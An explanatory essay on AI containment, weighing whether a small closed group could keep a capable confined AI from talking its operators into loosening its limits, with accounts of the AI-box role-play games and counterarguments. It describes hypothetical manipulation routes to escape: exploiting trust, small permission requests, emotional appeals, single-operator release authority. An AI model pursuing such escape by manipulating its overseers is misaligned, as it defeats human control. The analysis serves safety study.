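# Manipulation of Small, Closed Operator Teams by an AI They Keep Confined

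## A small closed group and the AI it keeps confined

Containment, also called boxing, means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, such as by cutting its network access and restricting whom it can communicate with. Writers on AI safety have discussed it for decades as a way to test or use a system whose goals nobody can vouch for. A contained system that does useful work still has to give its answers to someone, and that person can often change the limits.

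Suppose five people who share an ideology have trained a capable AI system together. They do not trust it, so they run it on machines in a building they control, with no network connection. Its only contact with the world is a text terminal. Each of them talks to it every day, mostly about the work they want from it. Each also has the administrator password, so any one of them can change the restrictions without asking the others. They are a closed group, meaning a small group whose members share an ideology, have little contact with outsiders and are intensely loyal to one another.

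An operator is anyone who talks to the confined system, reads its output or can change its restrictions. In a large company, these roles might belong to three separate groups of people. Here, all five members fill all three roles.

Loosening is any step an operator takes that gives the system more reach, from one extra permission to full release. An operator loosens the containment by plugging in a network cable for an hour to fetch a software update, or by carrying the whole system out of the building on a drive.

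### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Suppose the system asks one member for internet access so that it can finish a task sooner. If the member agrees because of reasons they can inspect and reject, the system has persuaded them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement through deception, emotional pressure or exploited trust, so it would include giving the member false reasons or exploiting their attachment to the system to get them to agree. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a false figure looks like a true one until somebody checks it, and a member who is free to inspect an argument may still lack the knowledge to find its flaw.

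Social engineering is manipulation aimed at getting past a security measure. The *social engineering* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions. The narrowest covers only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the widest includes gaining unauthorised access by winning a person's confidence and trust. The *social engineering* entry from SNIA, a data-storage trade association, repeats an international standard that also includes manipulating people into performing actions. The five-person case needs the wider definitions, because the system doesn't need a password if a member will change the setting for it.

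All these definitions involve trickery or manipulation, so none covers a member who loosens the containment because of an honest but mistaken argument, even though the system gains the same extra reach.

### The checks the group lacks

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive action so that no one person can complete it alone. NIST's *SoD* entry gives two examples. In payroll, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Under the two-person rule, any authorised user can begin an operation, but a different authorised user has to complete it. For the five members of this group, the two-person rule would let any member propose loosening the AI's confinement and require any other member to approve it. At present one member's consent is enough, so the AI only has to persuade the most pliable member at a weak moment. A simple probability model can quantify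 that weakness.

A related rule in NIST's catalogue of security controls, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* page, is that the people who administer access should not also administer the audits. In the five-person group, the same people set the restrictions and read the logs. According to the text, separation of duties reduces the risk of abuse "without collusion", so it offers much less protection against people who agree with each other. A two-person rule would stop a member who acts on impulse, but it would do less against an argument built on a belief that all five hold, since the second member may say yes for the same reason as the first. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

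Rotation means replacing the people in a sensitive post at intervals, which limits how long anyone is exposed. An outside check is review by someone who is independent of the group and can object or intervene. The five could adopt a two-person rule immediately, but rotation and an outside check would be much harder, because they have no reserve of fresh operators and an outside reviewer would have to learn what they have built. A sixth member recruited from among their sympathisers would not count as an outside check.

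### Why they would rely on containment

The five want the system's work, perhaps research or software for their cause, but they cannot make its goals trustworthy. A system that behaves well in front of its makers may have the aims they intended, or it may behave well because training rewarded good behaviour under observation. A transcript can look the same in both cases. Containment appears to let them get the work without knowing which is true.

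*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) treats containment mainly as a matter of safely testing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. It defines the problem as preventing the system from tampering with its environment without authorisation while preserving the integrity of the testers' observations. The difficulty is circular, because a test of whether testing is safe may itself be unsafe.

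They also sort containment measures by how much they burden the developers. Light measures are about as burdensome as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones severely hinder it. One heavy measure is to restrict the system's output to a few multiple-choice questions. That could stop it from persuading someone to release it, but it would also remove most of the reason for having it. The five accept the inconvenience of a machine without a network, but they keep unrestricted conversation because that is how they get work from the system.

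On this last point they go against the advice of Babcock and colleagues, who conclude that past some level of intelligence an untrusted system should have no two-way conversations at all, and that at a still higher level even its log files need careful handling. The paper offers thin evidence that operators can be manipulated, consisting of a general reference on human manipulability and some role-playing games in which a person guarding a pretended AI agreed to let it out. But it is right that conversation is the exposed part of the arrangement. A group can remove the network card and lose little, whereas it would lose nearly everything it built the system for if it removed the conversation.

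### What the scenario needs

Four conditions have to hold together before the five are in any danger of this kind.

The system must be capable, meaning here that it can understand its own situation and influence what a person does through conversation. Skill at mathematics or programming is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The AI needs a reason to seek more reach. It has one if more reach would help with whatever training has shaped it to pursue, whether or not it has feelings. Babcock and colleagues argue that many different goals lead to the same intermediate ones: passing the tests, taking control of the test environment, and influencing the world beyond it, for instance by copying the AI to other computers. They say this holds for a wide range of motivational systems, but certainly not all. An AI without these intermediate goals might talk to the five operators for years without asking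 for anything.

To get its limits loosened through manipulation, the AI must be able to communicate with people who can loosen them. The five-person case is the simplest example, since the person reading the screen also holds the password. If a sixth person held the password and never saw the output, one of the five would have to relay the AI's message, and it would have to remain persuasive when retold. This would make manipulation harder, but how much harder depends on how far the sixth person trusts the other five.

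### Where the idea of small groups comes from

The idea that a few people could build a world-changing AI is older than today's language models. Steven Byrnes (2025) recalls in *Foom & Doom 1* that it was commonly discussed a decade or two ago, with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as its chief advocate. In this "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, a small team with very little hardware takes a system from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Most researchers have since dropped the idea, and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, has cited Yudkowsky's expectation of a small group as evidence against his judgement. Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, still believes most of the story.

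By "brain-like" he means a system that learns by principles similar to the brain's, rather than one that simulates neurons. He argues mainly that the human brain proves such a method exists. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a rather small genome, and the same design that served humans on the savannah later let them build rockets. He concludes that language models lack a fairly simple core of intelligence, and that once someone finds it, training a human-level system from scratch will take roughly one consumer gaming graphics card (GPU).

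Byrnes explains the single-card estimate in an earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has around 10^14 synapses, and he estimates that each passes a signal once every one to ten seconds, which gives 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. He allows one arithmetic operation per signal. He argues that a program using the brain's methods directly should need perhaps a hundred times less computation than one that imitates neurons, so he regards 10^14 operations a second as a very conservative ceiling. A high-end gaming card of January 2023 performs 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. Byrnes gave 75% odds that, about three years after the method became widely known, one such card would be enough to run a human-level system at human speed.

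Running a system takes much less computation than training it, at least for language models. Byrnes again reasons from the brain: raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer uses only about twenty times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Extrapolating from language models gives a ratio of several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation for this gap, and the claim about *training* on a small machine depends heavily on it.

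He says himself that the figures are loose. In 2025 he put the training requirement at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. GPT-4, his reference point, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22, which would take the gaming card more than seven years. He guesses that a single card would take many months, but he expects researchers would instead use something like ten H100s, the data-centre chips that serve as a common unit of computing power, and finish in a couple of weeks. At about 10^15 operations a second each, ten H100s would need a little over three weeks, which is close to his estimate. "One consumer card" is therefore best read as shorthand for equipment that a handful of people could buy without attracting notice.

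Memory may be the weaker part of the argument. Jacob Cannell, who also writes on brain-inspired AI, objected that training would take about a thousand GPUs because of how much the system has to store. Byrnes disagreed, but in 2024 he raised his upper bound on what an adult brain stores from about 10 gigabytes to about 100, which is more than the card's memory can hold. He kept his headline odds the same.

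Because the hardware requirement is low, Byrnes estimates in *Foom & Doom 1* that tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known and developed. That number includes university groups and start-ups as well as any closed group. He also expects the step from the first impressive results to superintelligence to take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and five people would put in 30 person-years in six years. He thinks this step may well be complete before the developers have got past testing and exploration. If he is right, the people present at that point would be much like the five, working at a terminal with an untested system.

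He calls his own belief unpopular and estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He does not argue in the essay for his premise that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he expects people to find out quite soon whether it is true.

In a long comment beneath the essay, a reader raises a different objection, which would apply even if a new method does arrive. The commenter expects early versions of the method to be inefficient, and so to become useful first on very large clusters. Somebody with far more hardware would then have a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. By the time the small group succeeded, powerful AI would already have changed the world. Byrnes had answered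 a similar point in 2023. He argued that people run many more experiments on small machines than on giant ones, so a start-up or a university group might well find the method first and bring it to human level with the hardware it already had. Both arguments rely mostly on analogy.

Present-day AI development fits the majority view. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, attributes the most powerful systems to a handful of companies and laboratories on its *Leading AI companies* page. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five of the largest developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The smallest is about 60,000 times the ten chips that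 Byrnes has in mind.

The five do not have to start from nothing, however. Byrnes pointed out in 2023 that even if only a few closely monitored companies could train such systems, copies would leak sooner or later, and that further training of an existing system takes far less computing power. Developers also publish many models for download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Most of these are too large for a home computer, but in 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, at under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that small models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

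A group could therefore have a fluent and capable system in its building even if Byrnes is wrong about brains. But if the five have adapted a public model, other people already run close relatives of it without confinement, and releasing one more copy may change little. Their containment matters most if they have built something that nobody else has, and five people could do that only if a view of AI that most of the field rejects is right.

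## The case that a capable AI would talk its operators round

Suppose the five operators have built a system that nobody else has, and it is more capable than any of them. They removed its network card long ago, but they talk to it all day. Several of the people who have written most about containment expect this kind of confinement to fail through what the system says to its operators.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in 2002, in an imagined dialogue. One speaker proposes sealing the AI in hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. The other replies that the amount of security on the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure." Yudkowsky wrote that an AI that thinks faster and better than a person can "probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal", and that it would get out by making the person want to release it.

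Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who wrote *The AGI Containment Problem* with two others, was about as pessimistic. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* (2012), he reported a general consensus among researchers that nobody could keep up such confinement successfully. He had nonetheless designed a stricter version, which he said in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) might delay the harm while people benefited from the system.

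In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined an "oracle", a confined AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous, because an oracle with enough knowledge and skill could trick or persuade its controllers into giving it more control. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) included this risk in their engineering advice, saying that containment software should withstand social engineering by the confined AI as well as information leaks and cyberattacks.

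These writers disagree about what to do, but they all treat the operators as a weak part of the confinement. Yudkowsky counts boxing among the clever shortcuts that people propose to avoid the hard work of making an AI safe. The others want better boxes, for testing or to gain time.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning they share comes down to this:

1. Manipulation works on people, including people who have resolved to resist it.
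2. Skill at manipulation grows with intelligence, so a system far beyond human ability would be better at it than any person.
3. The system has plenty of time and needs to succeed only once.
4. A system that does useful work has to communicate, and what it communicates affects the people who read it.

If all four hold, the five will eventually loosen the containment. Yudkowsky goes further and thinks a sufficiently capable system could probably win over anyone who talks to it. The five would be in trouble even if it could only persuade one of them to grant it one useful permission.

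Few people dispute that manipulation works on people in general, but many doubt it would work on them. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky replied that people who can't think of an argument that would convince them have only failed to find one so far. This is a fair point about the limits of imagination, but it doesn't show that such an argument exists for every person.

The need to communicate is also hard to deny. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yampolskiy quotes, observed that a system which leaks no information at all is "impossible, or at least pointless", because nobody could interact with it or even observe it. But communication can be limited. Yampolskiy's own protocol allows only questions that a person could eventually answer unaided, with a restricted set of answers. In his example, a scientist has two equally promising cancer cures, each of which would take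 about three years to test, and the AI uses a single bit to tell the scientist which to try first. A good answer saves three years, and one bit gives the AI very little room to persuade anyone. The five, however, have kept unrestricted conversation.

Yampolskiy cites Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, on the advantage of time. Vinge asked readers to imagine being a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. He argued that over years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. At that ratio, a two-hour conversation lasts about 228 years for the prisoner. The prisoner would spend most of those years waiting, because they learn how an operator reacts only when the operator replies, at human speed.

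Whether one success is enough depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If the five operators catch the system trying to manipulate them and switch it off, it can't try again. It gets another chance only if they don't notice the attempt, or if they notice but keep the system running because they want the work it does.

The case depends mostly on the claim that skill at manipulation grows with intelligence. If it doesn't, the five operators are guarding something like a clever and very patient human prisoner. Supporters of the claim argue mainly from analogy. One example comes from *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser opened on a role-playing game's forum. A participant posting as Arenamontanus wrote that building defences around the methods human persuaders use would be a bit like chimpanzees building a trap for humans and making sure that no chimpanzee could get out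 of it.

Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* is a player's report on games in which one person pretends to be a confined AI. A commenter offered an analogy for the opposing view: convincing a two-year-old who hates you to eat their vegetables. The child is much less intelligent than the adult but can win by pigheadedness.

The two analogies differ over whether there is always something better to say. A stronger chess player wins because the position usually contains a better move to find, while there may be nothing that would persuade a person who has decided to refuse whatever they hear. This is the best reason to doubt that more intelligence always means more influence. However, the five can hardly refuse everything the system suggests, because they built it so that they could act on what it tells them. They would have to consider its advice about the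 work while ignoring anything it says about the restrictions they placed on it, but a request for more memory or a newer data set concerns both.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky devised the AI-box game as a reply to people who said that nothing could persuade them to let an AI out. Two people meet in a private text chat, where one plays the AI and the other, the gatekeeper, decides whether to release it. The first two games, in March and July 2002, had only two agreed rules, a minimum length of two hours and secrecy. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol afterwards, and says he had voluntarily followed its rules for the AI player in both games.

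The protocol requires the gatekeeper to keep talking until the minimum time is up. The gatekeeper may not turn away from the screen to listen to music, or arrange to destroy the AI as soon as it argues for its freedom. Otherwise the gatekeeper may resist by any means, including using bad logic, dropping out of character or refusing to be convinced.

The AI player may lie freely but may not make real-world threats or offer real rewards, such as paying the gatekeeper $100 after the game. The AI player also supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper pretends to run. The gatekeeper may take a week of game time to think, but the AI player may skip to the end of it.

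To win, the AI player must get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Neither does a partial loosening, such as a limited internet connection, even if a real AI could obviously use it to escape. A single gatekeeper makes the decision, may not consult friends, and settles any dispute about the rules.

Both players in an AI-box experiment keep everything but the outcome secret unless they agree otherwise. In a mailing-list message of 9 July 2002, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and decide that they wouldn't have been convinced.

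Yudkowsky made only a narrow claim for the game. Two days earlier he had written that its point was to prove wrong the people who couldn't imagine anything a superhuman AI might say to convince them. He saw no need to make it fair. He said that both sides should have a chance of winning in role-play, but that in the experiment, finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a perfectly good answer to the question.

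Eliezer Yudkowsky won both AI-box games he played in 2002, against Nathan Russell and David McFadzean. He would have owed them $10 and $20 respectively if he had lost. Later, people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them round, and he played three more games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His total of three wins and two losses matches Yampolskiy's count.

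Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page, he and Yudkowsky persuaded gatekeepers in many games but not all. The page gives no exact score for Corwin.

Tuxedage won the two games counted in the title in different roles. In one, Tuxedage was the gatekeeper and did not release Fjoelsvider, who was playing the AI. In the other, Tuxedage played the AI and was released by a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. By the end of 2013 Tuxedage was reporting three wins and three losses, which is correct only if the game as gatekeeper is excluded.

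Datawitch describes another release in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Datawitch began the game thinking it was impossible to lose, but gave in after about four hours to a housemate called Ra, who played the AI.

Players who fail as the AI sometimes also publish accounts of their games. One lost to an anonymous gatekeeper after two hours and 20 minutes. By then the gatekeeper had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to round-the-clock video from people's phones, and had let it release nanobots into the atmosphere. The gatekeeper still won under Yudkowsky's rules, but a real operator who agreed to the same things would have given up nearly all containment.

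| AI player | Gatekeeper | Games | Releases | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, March 2002 | Nathan Russell | 1 | 1 | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, July 2002 | David McFadzean | 1 | 1 | Yudkowsky |
| Yudkowsky, higher stakes | People who offered the money | 3 | 1 | *Shut up and do the impossible!* |
| Justin Corwin | People he approached | 26 | Many, not all | AI Alignment Forum |
| Tuxedage, to the end of 2013 | SoundLogic and others | 6 | 3 | Tuxedage's own tally |
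| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | 1 | 0 | Tuxedage |
| Ra | Datawitch | 1 | 1 | Datawitch |
| A first-time player | Anonymous | 1 | 0 | The player |

### How much the games prove

Leaving out Corwin, the table shows seven releases in 14 games. That rate almost certainly overstates how often gatekeepers give in, because a gatekeeper who wins after two dull hours has little to write about. One reader of Datawitch's report had won as gatekeeper and wondered how many others had done so without telling anyone. Another had easily beaten a friend in about 2015. If players reported every release but only one refusal in ten, the seven refusals would represent 70, and the release rate would fall to seven in 77, or about 9%. Nobody knows the real reporting rate. Even Tuxedage, who had won as the AI, called a gatekeeper's defeat a statistical anomaly.

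Yudkowsky calls the results of the games "strictly anecdotal evidence". Yampolskiy draws a much stronger conclusion from them, writing that Yudkowsky demonstrated that even human-level intelligence is enough to escape from a box.

The money at stake may have affected the results. Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won both games in which the gatekeeper stood to earn at most $20 by refusing, but only one of the three in which a release would cost the gatekeeper thousands. This fits the complaint that gatekeepers give in because nothing is at stake, but five games can't establish it. Even if the stakes made no difference, three releases spread at random over five games would include both low-stakes games 30% of the time. The gatekeepers also differed. Yudkowsky thought the people who offered him large sums were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them.

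The gatekeeper who lost the expensive game later said he had intended not to care about the money, because he wanted to see how Yudkowsky did it. He doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to hold out. Some of Datawitch's readers were willing to bet on that opinion. One offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, staking between $10,000 and $100,000, and predicted that nobody would accept.

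An operator of a real system would have a much stronger motive to refuse than any of these players, but the system would also have much more to offer. In the game, the AI player can describe a cure for cancer, but the gatekeeper knows it isn't real. The five might be looking at a cure that works, or at whatever their cause most needs, with more to follow if they grant one more permission. The game's low stakes therefore weaken both the gatekeeper's motive to refuse and the AI player's offer, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

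The players also selected themselves. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who advocated boxing a superhuman AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That suited his purpose, but it meant his sample was confident people who already took the danger of AI seriously and enjoyed arguing about it. SoundLogic agreed to play partly out of curiosity about what argument could work. One commenter on that game wondered whether such gatekeepers lose because they are too good at taking arguments seriously, a problem the commenter thought was less common among the general public.

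That would be a reason to discount the results for most workplaces, but it is a weaker reason for the five, who have also spent years on a shared theory of AI and would find the system's opinions interesting. Corwin's games might have helped here, since he sought out his own gatekeepers, but they add little without an exact score or a description of those people.

Secrecy is the games' main weakness as evidence. An outsider can't tell whether a gatekeeper was honestly persuaded, took a bribe, or decided that a reported release would make people more careful about AI. When a sceptic in Byzantine Laser's thread asked for any proof that the games had happened as described, Arenamontanus answered only that some of the people involved were personal acquaintances and very sincere. Tuxedage's win over SoundLogic has slightly better support, because another person read the logs and confirmed that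 the players had followed the rules. The AI Alignment Forum also lists a game that has a published log, between players called MileyCyrus and Dorikka.

There are decent reasons to keep the transcripts private. Datawitch said things in the game that Datawitch would not want online, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently in public. A gatekeeper who expected an audience would also have a strong incentive not to look like a fool. One reader suggested having a trusted third party read the transcript and publish only whether it showed a bribe, or a gatekeeper giving in to promote AI safety. That would have barely burdened the players and made each game considerably more useful as evidence.

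A subtler difficulty is that the gatekeeper is playing a role. The character knows the AI project well, and within the fiction the AI's cures are real. A conscientious player might release the AI because the character would, while quite sure that they themselves would not. Hal Finney (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, asked why the gatekeepers had wanted to keep the AI in at all. He proposed that outsiders question them publicly before the game, so that everyone could see how firm they were. Yudkowsky added the suggestion to his page.

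Yudkowsky's original rules for the AI-box game let a gatekeeper step out of the fiction and simply refuse. Tuxedage's revised rules make it harder to stay detached by forbidding gatekeepers to do other things during the game or answer every message with a single letter, which the rules say breaks immersion. These restrictions make the game more like working with a system whose output somebody has to read. They also make it harder to know whether a gatekeeper released the AI because of its argument or because of the story.

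Defenders of the games reply that a human player is a weak substitute for the system in question. Datawitch lost in one evening to a friend of roughly equal ability, under rules that forbade trickery at the moment of release. A superhuman system would be quicker, know far more, and face its operators for eight hours a day instead of four hours once. Since human players sometimes win, such a system should win more often.

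The reasoning is sound if the gatekeeper stays the same, but in the scenario the gatekeeper is an operator who believes that the danger is real and may have years of work to lose. A release in a game therefore can't set a minimum for how often operators would give in, even if the system would outdo every human player. Datawitch, who was certain before the game that a superhuman AI could get out, doesn't claim that the game sets such a minimum and calls the result "weak evidence".

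If the reports of the games are honest, several people said in advance that they could not lose and then lost to another human within hours. The five operators may be equally sure of themselves, but their certainty should count for very little.

Asked later whether releasing the AI had been the right decision, SoundLogic said no, and described a phase of wanting to let it out that lasted quite a while. In a game, it doesn't matter if the regret comes too late. With a real system, the value of a change of heart depends on whether it comes before or after the release, which depends in turn on whether anything makes the operator wait. The games also fail to test the effect of such a wait, because Yudkowsky's rules let the AI player skip ahead.

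The game's rules also leave the gatekeeper with nobody else to consult. Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's objection that real prisoners must often argue for their release and very few get out that way. A prison has layers of staff, checks on decisions and penalties for disloyal guards, so persuading one person is not enough. This is a fair criticism of the game, but the five operators have no such layers. At two in the morning, one of them can be alone in the building with sole power to release the AI and nobody independent to ask, which is quite close to the situation in the game.

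### Whether more gatekeepers would help

A small team is easier to screen than a large one, but some of those who expect the AI to get out argue that even five operators are less safe than one gatekeeper. In discussions of the games on LessWrong, the forum where many of the players met, they point out that each new gatekeeper has their own weaknesses. If a project has already hired its most reliable person, every further recruit lowers the team's average reliability. And once the AI has won over one member, that person can help persuade the others face to face.

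A critic on the same forum answered that a group of mutually suspicious people is much harder to convince than one person, and that no competent security design would leave the decision to a single gatekeeper. The reply was that, against a superhuman mind, adding people is like making a five-inch fence half an inch higher. The critic thought that half an inch understated the added protection by orders of magnitude.

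Much of this disagreement is about the rule for release. If everyone has to agree, each additional person is one more refusal for the AI to overcome, unless they all give way for the same reason. But any of the five can act alone, so each additional person gives the AI another opportunity. They also chose each other for loyalty, so they lack the degree of mutual suspicion the critic was relying on.

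Yudkowsky sketched several committee versions of the game in 2002 and left them for others to run. In one, each gatekeeper can physically free the AI but is allowed to do so only if all of them agree. The AI can talk to each gatekeeper in secret, and each can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. The five would be in almost exactly that position if they promised one another to act unanimously and left the passwords as they are. None of the games in the table tested this arrangement.

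## The case that a few determined operators can hold firm

Some people who read about the AI-box games conclude that they would have said no, and there are decent arguments on their side: a project can choose and train its operators, operators can refuse to discuss release, people are wary of claims that would seriously harm them if believed, and there may be a limit to what anyone can achieve by talking, however intelligent they are. But these arguments are mostly about well-run institutions or the general public, and the five operators don't fit either description.

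### Choosing and training the operators

Most research on human error in security deals with laypeople, or with employees spread through a large company. Very few people need to talk to a confined AI, however, and Babcock and colleagues point out in their 2017 guidelines that a project can make the problem easier by screening and training them carefully. They also warn that these people could face "extremely clever trickery", and careful selection does not make the AI any less capable of it.

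The essay *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* is more confident. Its author had read Tuxedage's accounts of the games and could see how a gatekeeper might lose, but believed a trained one could beat an opponent much stronger than any human who had played the AI. The essay doesn't describe the training. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues wrote that nobody had explored countermeasures to the strategies AI players use.

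The essay also assumes that the first human-level AI will come from something like the Manhattan Project, the huge wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, with safety research alongside the main work. Its author thinks such a system is incredibly unlikely to appear in somebody's basement, and says in the discussion below the essay that a small effort probably wouldn't succeed at all. The essay's optimism about training therefore applies to a world where the five would never build an AI that requires it.

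The five chose one another for belief and loyalty, but a person can have both and still be lonely, easily flattered or bad at admitting a mistake. If one applicant in ten makes a suitable operator, a laboratory with five posts to fill can interview 50 people and turn 45 away. The five can't turn anyone away like this, because barring one of them from the terminal for being too suggestible would remove a fifth of the workforce and might end a friendship. Nobody outside the group is in a position to tell that person for them.

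Training has the same difficulty. Babcock and colleagues suggest real-time external supervision, which the project should test with varied drills. The five could run drills on one another, and an AI-box game takes only an evening. But the person who writes a drill can't be surprised by it, and probably has the same blind spots as the people who take it. The drill would mostly teach them how they react to a friend pretending to be the system.

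The guidelines also suggest stopping the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. The five could do that without outside help. But the system would also lose its knowledge of the project every night, unless they carefully rebuilt its notes each morning with everything personal left out.

A small group has the advantage that it is probably less likely to include someone who would help the system escape without realising it. Babcock and colleagues worry that the actions that free a system may look harmless, especially to people who don't understand what plugging something in can do. Yudkowsky gives the example of a night janitor with a mobile phone, whom he excluded from his game. The five have no janitor, and all of them know what a network cable does. They are probably safer than many large laboratories from this kind of mistake, but less safe from an appeal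 aimed at one of them personally.

### Refusing to discuss release

The essay *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* calls "Just Say No" a winning strategy for a gatekeeper, and finds it surprising that a few hours of talk could wear down a commitment. It doubts that Yudkowsky, if the authorities jailed him for tax evasion, could talk his way out within hours, whatever his record in the AI-box games. That doubt is reasonable, but the five operators lack a prison's layers of staff.

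Comments under *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* describe how refusal might work in practice. One commenter suggested deciding beforehand to answer every offer by saying that it may well be true but the AI is staying in, and expected this to mean two hours of boredom. For a real system, the comments suggest sleeping on a plausible argument and discussing it with other intelligent people. Yudkowsky's rules allowed flat refusal but not waiting overnight or seeking outside advice.

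A fixed refusal is powerful because an operator who has decided not to weigh the AI's case can lose every argument and still keep it confined. An operator who promises to release the system if they can't rebut its case has to find the flaw every time, even though the system may reason far better than they do.

How much usefulness an operator gives up by refusing to talk to the system depends on what they refuse, though the usual objection is that they give up much of it.

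| What the operators refuse | What it costs them | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| To discuss release | Almost nothing | Requests for smaller permissions, and any advice or code they act on |
| To change any restriction | Delays whenever a task needs new data, software or hardware | Any advice or code they act on |
| To hold open-ended conversations, leaving only a few yes-or-no answers | Most of what they built the system for | Very little |

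Babcock and colleagues doubt that developers would accept anything as strict as the last row, particularly in a race, because any developer who did would fall behind. The second row looks like the sensible compromise, and a group that followed it would be much safer than the five are now.

It would still leave a gap, because the five could refuse every request from the system and then use an internet-connected laptop to run a program it had written. That would loosen its confinement even though nobody had asked them to release anything. To close the gap, they would have to inspect everything the system makes before using it, but they built the system partly to do work they can't do themselves.

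In a professional laboratory, an operator who has had enough can go home and leave the request for somebody who has never spoken to the system. Any of the five can wait overnight before deciding on a request, and a standing rule requiring this would be little burden. A second opinion is harder to get, because the other four talk to the same system every day and whoever the operator consults may already have heard and accepted the argument.

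The five also have more to lose by refusing. An employee draws the same salary whether or not the system gets its update, but the five have given years to a cause, and every refusal delays it. Refusing is easy on an ordinary day, but it would be much harder if the system offered them the result they had built it to find.

### Vigilance about costly claims

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most scholars have thought. He sets out the evolutionary part of his case in the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Communication lasts only if both sides benefit from it on average. If listening had mostly harmed the listeners, they would have evolved to stop, just as animals that live in caves may lose their sight. People can safely listen as much as they do because they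 check what they hear and who is saying it.

He also draws on an earlier review he wrote of mass persuasion, covering religion, demagogues, propaganda, advertising and rumours. In its abstract, reproduced by Ethical Psychology (2017), he finds that all of these change minds much less than people think, and that people are even less likely to accept beliefs that would lead them to act in ways that harm them. A plea for release should meet strong resistance of this kind, since release could do enormous harm and the five already distrust the system making the plea.

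Mercier's distinction between intuitive and reflective beliefs also supports the case for holding firm. Intuitive beliefs, such as the belief that there is a desk in front of you, guide what you do. Reflective beliefs can be just as confident but mostly have little effect on behaviour. Someone who has seen their boss shredding documents tends to keep quiet out of fear, while someone with only a conspiracy theory will tell everybody. So one of the five could come to agree that the system deserves its freedom and argue for it over dinner for months without ever touching the cable.

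However, Mercier also counts simple testimony as a source of intuitive belief. If his wife tells him she will be at home tonight, he acts as though he had seen it. If a system has given the five operators accurate reports for a year, they may act the same way when it reports that a task has failed for lack of a software update. They might hardly notice such a report, though they would be on their guard against a speech about freedom.

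Mercier's evidence about mass persuasion also applies rather poorly to the five. In an interview about AI with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the main obstacle to persuasion is attention, because hardly anyone reads the brilliant book or the thousandth article. But he assumed that the philosopher Peter Singer would be far more persuasive if he could talk to each reader in person, and he mentioned an experiment in which a 20-minute doorstep conversation had a small but discernible effect on attitudes. He thought many such conversations might add up, but found it hard to imagine anyone holding them on a large scale.

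The system only has to persuade five people, who give it their attention every day. An eight-hour shift has room for 24 twenty-minute conversations. Mercier did say that the speaker should be someone the listener has no reason to distrust, though he also said that language models are not his area. The five have plenty of reason to distrust the system's goals, but they may still come to trust its competence completely.

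Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* quotes Mercier as saying that persuading people of something that goes against their views or plans takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". The reviewer agrees that people aren't gullible by nature, but replies that they are credulous about whatever fits their views and plans, which leaves deceivers plenty of room. Mercier, for example, writes in his book that he once gave twenty euros to a stranger who said he was a doctor without his wallet. He says that once he had accepted that the man was a doctor, it followed that he could trust him with the money, and that calling him a fraud to his face would have been awkward.

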